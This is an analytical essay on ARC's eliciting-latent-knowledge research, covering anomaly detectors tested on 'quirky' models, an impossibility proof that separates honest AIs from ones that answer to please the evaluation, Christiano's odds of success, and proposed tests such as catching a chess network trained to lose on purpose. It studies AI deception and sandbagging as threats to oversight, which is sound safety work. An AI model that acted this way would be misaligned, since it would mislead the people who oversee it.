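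### Anomaly detection on quirky models

EleutherAI tested mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), ARC's proposal to flag outputs that arise for an unusual reason, on quirky models. These models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:", but followed a fixed rule that was only sometimes right when it began with "Bob:". The detector learned what was normal from Alice prompts and had to flag Bob prompts without any labelled examples of them.

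EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that a simple detection technique achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on Mistral 7B, and nearly 0.99 where the models had learned the quirk strongly. Its follow-up, *mad research update 2*, describes the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where detection was much worse on everything except arithmetic. The newer model still showed the quirk, and its average loss across the tasks was lower. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

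The researchers found that the distance between the average activations in Alice's and Bob's contexts explained most of the variation in the detectors' performance. The detectors did well when this distance was large and badly when it was small. This falls short of what ARC had in mind, because two contexts can be far apart for reasons unrelated to how the model reaches its answer.

EleutherAI also tried to get closer to the model's actual reasons for an output by estimating how much each internal component contributed to it. Its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods based on these estimates consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Detection improved when EleutherAI judged a whole batch of cases together, but this is less useful to an overseer who has to decide about one plan.

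Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tried many features and scoring rules and found detectors that worked very well on some tasks but not on others. An overseer wouldn't know in advance which kind of task they had. The detectors used convenient substitutes for the kind of explanations ARC wants, which nobody can yet produce for a language model. The results show that these substitutes aren't reliable, but they are only weak evidence against mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC defined it.

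### Progress on average, or a bet on generalisation

These results can be read as practical progress without worst-case guarantees. Researchers can now often recover facts that a model denies knowing, and they can compare methods on public models, including a set of 56 with hidden behaviours that Anthropic released in 2026. Activation oracles work on fine-tuned models even though their training included none. An auditor can combine several imperfect methods, none of which has to work on every conceivable network. ARC's worst-case research has produced no comparable result on language models, and its only experiment on them is the one on rare outputs.

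The other reading is that every one of these methods relies on favourable generalisation. Researchers develop a method on questions with known answers and hope that it will also work where nobody knows the answer. Hopkins and colleagues tested a fairly small change, from some kinds of lie to others, and most of the benefit of training disappeared. The change from planted secrets to knowledge nobody can check is larger. That knowledge may involve concepts that people don't have, and there may be no concealment for an attack to overcome.

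Mathematics partly supports the second reading. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the problem using diagrams of causes and effects. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't base feedback on it directly. They can reward only answers that pass an evaluation based on what they observe.

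Friedl and colleagues compare an honest AI with one that predicts how the evaluation will turn out and answers accordingly. If the evaluations in training are always correct, both AIs earn the full reward. A training method based only on an AI's behaviour therefore cannot favour the honest one, and they prove that no such method is certain to produce it. This makes the comparison between the direct translator and the human simulator exact. It also shows that the problem cannot be blamed only on mistakes in the feedback.

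The theorem leaves two possibilities open. It covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a penalty on how the reporter works internally, which is what ARC looked for in 2022. It also rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so training could still produce an honest AI nearly every time. Researchers who rely on average-case methods are counting on the second possibility. The theorem doesn't establish how likely it is, and experiments with planted secrets estimate that likelihood only for questions that somebody can answer.

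The strength of the evidence for the bet depends on the task. It is fairly good when the task is to find a fact that people could understand and that a model is suppressing, although prompts often work better than tools that examine the model's internals. It is poor when the task is to judge whether a model believes what it says, at least if fine-tuning has taught the model to lie. There is almost no direct evidence either way on the hard cases of 2021, such as a fake diamond that no person could recognise. The experiments haven't supplied the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues found missing in 2021, and they show that generalisation can fail well before the questions become impossible to check.

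## Whether the agenda can be shown to fail, and the tests named so far

After five years, ARC has neither explained a trained network well enough to tell a real diamond from a fake nor concluded that nobody can. Its critics can reasonably ask what result would make it abandon the agenda.

### Why no failure has been final

The no-coincidence principle holds that every surprising mathematical or computational fact has a reasonably short explanation. Finding an explanation for a particular fact supports the principle, but if nobody finds one, ARC can say that people haven't found it yet. Christiano argued in *Returning to ARC* that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind, but that claim includes no deadline. Winer's overview for ARC allows the same defense. He says ARC doesn't claim that every heuristic argument is correct, only that when one fails,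 a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure.

Matolcsi's example was the Hadamard conjecture about square tables of +1 and −1, in which any two rows must agree in exactly half their positions. The presumption of independence gives the wrong answer here even for small tables. Two random rows of length 20 agree in exactly half their positions with probability of about 0.176. A table of 20 rows has 190 pairs of rows, and there are 2<sup>400</sup> ways to fill it in. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable tables would be:

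2<sup>400</sup> × 0.176<sup>190</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−76</sup>

So there should be no tables of that size, but they exist. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest size with no known table. In August 2026, three researchers announced tables for all twelve missing sizes below 2,000. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) checked these tables in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* and listed 95 of the 2,500 multiples of four up to 10,000 as still open.

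Each new table proves the conjecture for its size, but doesn't explain why every size should have one. The new tables make the conjecture a little more likely to be true. Failed searches for a simple explanation, however many there are, can't rule one out.

ARC still has no definition of "mechanistic", which is another reason a test might not show that the agenda has failed. If a method based on sampling wins a contest, ARC can say that method isn't mechanistic, and if a mechanistic method loses, ARC can expect a better one later.

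ARC has also changed its goals before reaching them, which makes a deadline a weak test of progress. Christiano had expected to know by the end of 2022 if the research was not making progress, but by then ARC had switched from penalties on the reporter to heuristic explanations. It later put aside the general definition of a heuristic estimator, and then anomaly detection, without showing that either was impossible.

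### What ARC can no longer excuse

ARC's defenders can answer that its individual proposals regularly fail, often because ARC itself refutes them. Its researchers published counterexamples to every main family of contest entries, proved that no fast detector can find every backdoor, and rejected their own "accuracy" condition for estimators after two trial problems. These results show that ARC takes evidence seriously, but they only partly answer the charge, which is about the assumption that a suitable explanation exists and that someone can find it. All these proposals rely on that assumption.

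ARC's claims in 2026 are easier to falsify than its earlier ones. Christiano told Matolcsi that ARC's new answers were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and thought this was good because ARC would either succeed or fail sooner. For instance, a failure in a purely computational setting now counts against ARC, because ARC can no longer attribute it to an empirical regularity.

Christiano added two more commitments in *Returning to ARC*. In a footnote, he says ARC believes that for *all* problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does. In the comments, he says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

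Together with the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, these commitments turn "there is an explanation" into a claim with limits on running time and error. A critic could in principle refute it by finding a training process for which no explaining algorithm stays within those limits. This would be very hard in practice because ARC hasn't fixed how many times longer than training the explaining may take, and without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove that no mechanistic method works. The limits still help because they make failure noticeable. If a network takes a minute to train and years of work produce no explanation, the claim looks doubtful even though nobody has disproved it.

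A failure to find explanations could still be excused, because Christiano's hope is only that gradient descent could find them *if* people knew how to set up the search, and the time people spend working out the set-up isn't counted as part of the search. This excuse may weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano said in October 2026 that AI had achieved a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in the past month. ARC is hiring someone to automate its research. If systems that strong spend a year on a network with 432 weights and still can't explain it, it will be harder to argue that nobody has looked properly.

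### Christiano's two bets

Christiano announced on 4 August 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. He called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case ordinary alignment methods break down, and estimated a 20–30% chance that they would do so before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

He said the plan rests mainly on two bets:

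1. All computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely.
2. Finding the explanation of an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He calls this much riskier and puts it at "less than 50-50".

He argues for the second bet from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so if gradient descent can find more complex phenomena, perhaps it can explain them too. But some explanations took a long time. Anyone can find the pattern that Chebyshev noticed in the primes by counting, but explaining it took decades and far more work. The history therefore supports the first bet better than the second.

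Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A footnote defines these goals:

- ARC can find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work on models trained on real data, and separate facts about the environment from the model's own computation.
- The explanations give estimates as good as ARC wants, including answers that sampling can't practically provide but that should be easy for someone who understood the model.

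ARC could miss these goals even if both bets are right, for example by running out of time, so its defenders could still call the bets sound after a failure. Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the overall risk by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He thought few other projects offered as much.

He also said that if ARC fails, there is a "significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means between February and August 2027. This is more useful than the 2021 statement because it comes with a definition of success, but he didn't put a number on "significant" or say which results would convince him that ARC had failed.

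The window may also be short given the pace of AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. ARC could get a promising result in the summer of 2027 and have no time to extend it to real data.

### The odds people have given

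| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | December 2021 | 50% | ELK is solvable in the worst case |
| Christiano | Late 2022 | Maybe 20% | Some formal conjecture about telling mechanisms apart is true and enough to rule out tampering |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | 2025 | Usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plan works |
| Matolcsi | 2025 | About 0% | The same plan works |
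| Christiano | August 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves the three goals above in time |
| Christiano, according to BetaKit | October 2026 | Closer to 10% than 50% | ARC succeeds |

Christiano's first figure, 50%, is about whether a solution exists, and his last, 10%, is about whether ARC achieves its goals in time, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much confidence he has lost. In October, he added that ARC's research could become useful but probably won't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI, as a 10% chance implies.

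Matolcsi was nervous about giving a figure so close to zero. But he explained that the stakes are so high that even a small probability, adopted only for fear of seeming overconfident, would oblige him to go back to work at ARC. His figure therefore reflects his own view of the plan, with no allowance for the possibility that his former colleagues know better. He and Christiano agree that the plan will probably fail, but disagree about whether the chance of success is large enough to justify the work.

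### Tests that people have named

ARC has not published a list of conditions for success, but its researchers and critics have named several tests in different places.

| Test | Who named it | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduce the accuracy of the AlgZoo networks from their weights | ARC, and Christiano called it a "huge milestone" | ARC has fully explained the smallest network in its main family and roughly matches sampling on the next, but not on the one with 432 weights |
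| Explain several networks that do different algorithmic tasks, using one method | Matolcsi | No published method |
| Fully understand one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice | Winer | None when he wrote his overview |
| Find explanations at a cost no greater than training | Neyman and Christiano | No general method for trained networks whose cost anyone could measure |
| Predict the winner of randomly played chess games better than sampling | Christiano | No published solution from ARC |
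| Explain why a chess network's scores match the results of games | Christiano, replying to a reader | No published solution from ARC |

On 12 November 2026, more than three months into Christiano's window, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview. That is only weak evidence of a lack of progress, because ARC took about a year to publish its full 2025 results on random networks.

Matolcsi's test is harder than the AlgZoo test if ARC may explain each AlgZoo network separately. He said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that explained different networks doing different tasks, and would then have some hope for more realistic cases. An explanation for only one task, such as finding the second-largest number, would also impress him, but he would have to study the details before changing his mind much. His distinction makes sense because people can explain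 a single small network through patient work that would never scale.

Winer's test is the least exact. He didn't say how long ARC can go without finding a good toy example before it's a red flag, or what makes an example non-trivial. ARC could easily present a very simple case and claim to have passed, or ask for more time.

### What explaining a chess engine would involve

Chess is a useful middle step between AlgZoo and language models. Its rules are exact, anyone can check a prediction by playing out games, and chess networks play much better than people. Researchers also don't have to describe the questions people will ask, as they would for a chatbot. Christiano still expects an explanation of a chess network to be as hard to find as one of a language model.

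A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what ARC would count as an explanation of Leela Chess Zero or of NNUE, the small network that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. Christiano said an explanation should predict how often one chess program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. It should also help find positions the program handles badly, by identifying an assumption that its good play relies on and breaking that assumption.

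For NNUE, he suggested first estimating, without a neural network, how often White wins from a given position when both sides make random legal moves. The estimate has to be more accurate than one made by playing out random games with the same compute. He thought this was probably very tractable, and expected a solution to track how features of the position change during the game and to become more precise by including more of the interactions between them. The algorithm should be roughly no more complex than the rules of chess.

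The second step is to explain why NNUE's evaluation of a position correlates with who wins such random games. Christiano said such an explanation would be a huge deal for ARC and perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

The first step could fail quite soon. ARC's conjecture covers all problems, so it implies that the right estimator for random chess exists. If a serious attempt at a problem that Christiano considers tractable makes no progress, that should count against his judgement about the harder ones. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because random play involves no trained network and so doesn't test whether anyone can find the structure a network has learned.

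Chess also allows a test that is closer to ELK. Christiano said an explanation should reveal when a model decides not to play well, because the estimated chance of winning would be lower for those games. Researchers could train a network to lose on purpose in positions that random testing almost never reaches, then check whether ARC's method, given the record of training, detects the lower chance of winning. But they would still know the right answer, because they could set up those positions and play them out.

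### How much one result should change the odds

A test is useful only if a sound agenda is more likely to pass it than an unsound one. Take Christiano's 10% as the starting probability that ARC can reach its goals, and suppose that ARC attempts one of the harder tests by August 2027. The other numbers here are invented. If the agenda is sound, it has a 60% chance of passing, and if it isn't, it has a 10% chance. After a pass, the probability that the agenda is sound is:

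(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

After a failure, it is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 5%

A pass changes the odds much more than a failure does, because most people already expect the agenda to fail. The same invented test gives different results for people who start with other probabilities:

| Starting probability | After a pass | After a failure |
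|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (an invented stand-in for "about zero") | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |

Someone as sceptical as Matolcsi would take the plan seriously only if the agenda passed several fairly independent tests, or one test that an unsound agenda would almost never pass. He may see his own test as the second kind, since he said that a pass would greatly surprise him.

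ARC may also reach August 2027 without having succeeded or admitted failure. Suppose a sound agenda would still be unfinished by then nine times out of ten, while ARC would have recognised half of all real failures. An unfinished agenda would then raise the probability that the agenda is sound from 10% to about 17%, because a failing one would often have been abandoned already. But if ARC would have recognised only one failure in ten, the probability would stay at 10%. The lack of an outcome is therefore informative only to people who trust ARC to notice and report its own failure, and ARC's habit of changing goals is a reason for caution.

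### Results that could mislead

Further gains on random networks are the most likely source of misplaced confidence. ARC already has strong results on them, so it would probably get more whether or not it can explain a trained network. If the chance of another such gain is 90% for a sound agenda and 80% for an unsound one, the gain raises the probability that the agenda is sound from 10% to only 11%. It would therefore be weak evidence about ELK, even if the paper, the prizes and the large reduction in error are all real.

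A claimed explanation can also be circular. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader posted a summary, written by a language model, of a tool said to explain the 432-weight AlgZoo network completely. The tool sorts the network's mistakes by which two neighbouring ranks it confuses, and the total accuracy comes to 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. But sampling has random error, and settling the sixth decimal place would take roughly 180 billion runs. We would expect an exact match if the tool sorted the mistakes from one sample into groups and then added them up again, which would work for any network. The reader has kept the code private, so outsiders can't check whether the tool does this.

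Some failures could mislead too. If sampling wins the second phase of ARC's public contest, that will count against ARC's approach on deep random networks, but trained networks, unlike random ones, have structure that a good explanation could exploit. ARC's trouble with AlgZoo may also come partly from how narrow those networks are. A failure is more informative if ARC said beforehand that it expected to succeed.

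Even passing every test in the table wouldn't show whether winning both bets would be transformative for alignment. Christiano is convinced it would be, though he says this shouldn't be obvious to others. One commenter objected that no explanation of a model can determine what its users want. For example, whether an employee did what the manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and the effects on other people, and the employee's brain doesn't contain all of that. ELK is partly protected from this objection because it covers only plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. But none of the named tests includes a question whose answer people can't check, so ARC could pass all of them without eliciting any latent knowledge in the original sense.

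### Who could judge

ARC decides what counts as mechanistic, so it can't be the only judge of whether it has succeeded. Christiano still describes leading ARC as his primary role in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), but he now also holds positions at two organisations that might otherwise review its work. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The foundation says he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI, and from all model evaluations, in his government role. This addresses one conflict of interest, but ARC would still need someone else to assess its work.

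Matolcsi would be a good judge in some ways, since he knows the agenda from the inside and said in advance what would impress him. But when Christiano answered his critique in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly. Mathematicians can check ARC's theorems and AIcrowd can score its estimators, but neither can easily judge whether an explanation captures what a model knows.

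Using AI systems as judges is also a problem on alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, where an automated researcher can make mistakes that people with flawed judgement don't notice. Anthropic lists eliciting latent knowledge among these tasks, in contrast to failures such as deception that already have public benchmarks. An AI could easily produce a long, convincing but wrong explanation of a network, and ARC doesn't intend its explanations to be short enough for people to read.

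Numerical tests avoid much of this difficulty. An outside group could train small networks on tasks that ARC hasn't seen, record every step of training, and build in some behaviour too rare to show up in samples. ARC would submit a program in advance, which would have to estimate each network's accuracy and the rate of the rare behaviour within a fixed amount of computation. Nobody would have to define "mechanistic", because ordinary sampling would miss the rare behaviour. The group could also train pairs of networks that give the same answers for different reasons, and test whether the program can tell them apart. AIcrowd's contest already has much of what is needed to score such a test, but so far only for networks with random weights.
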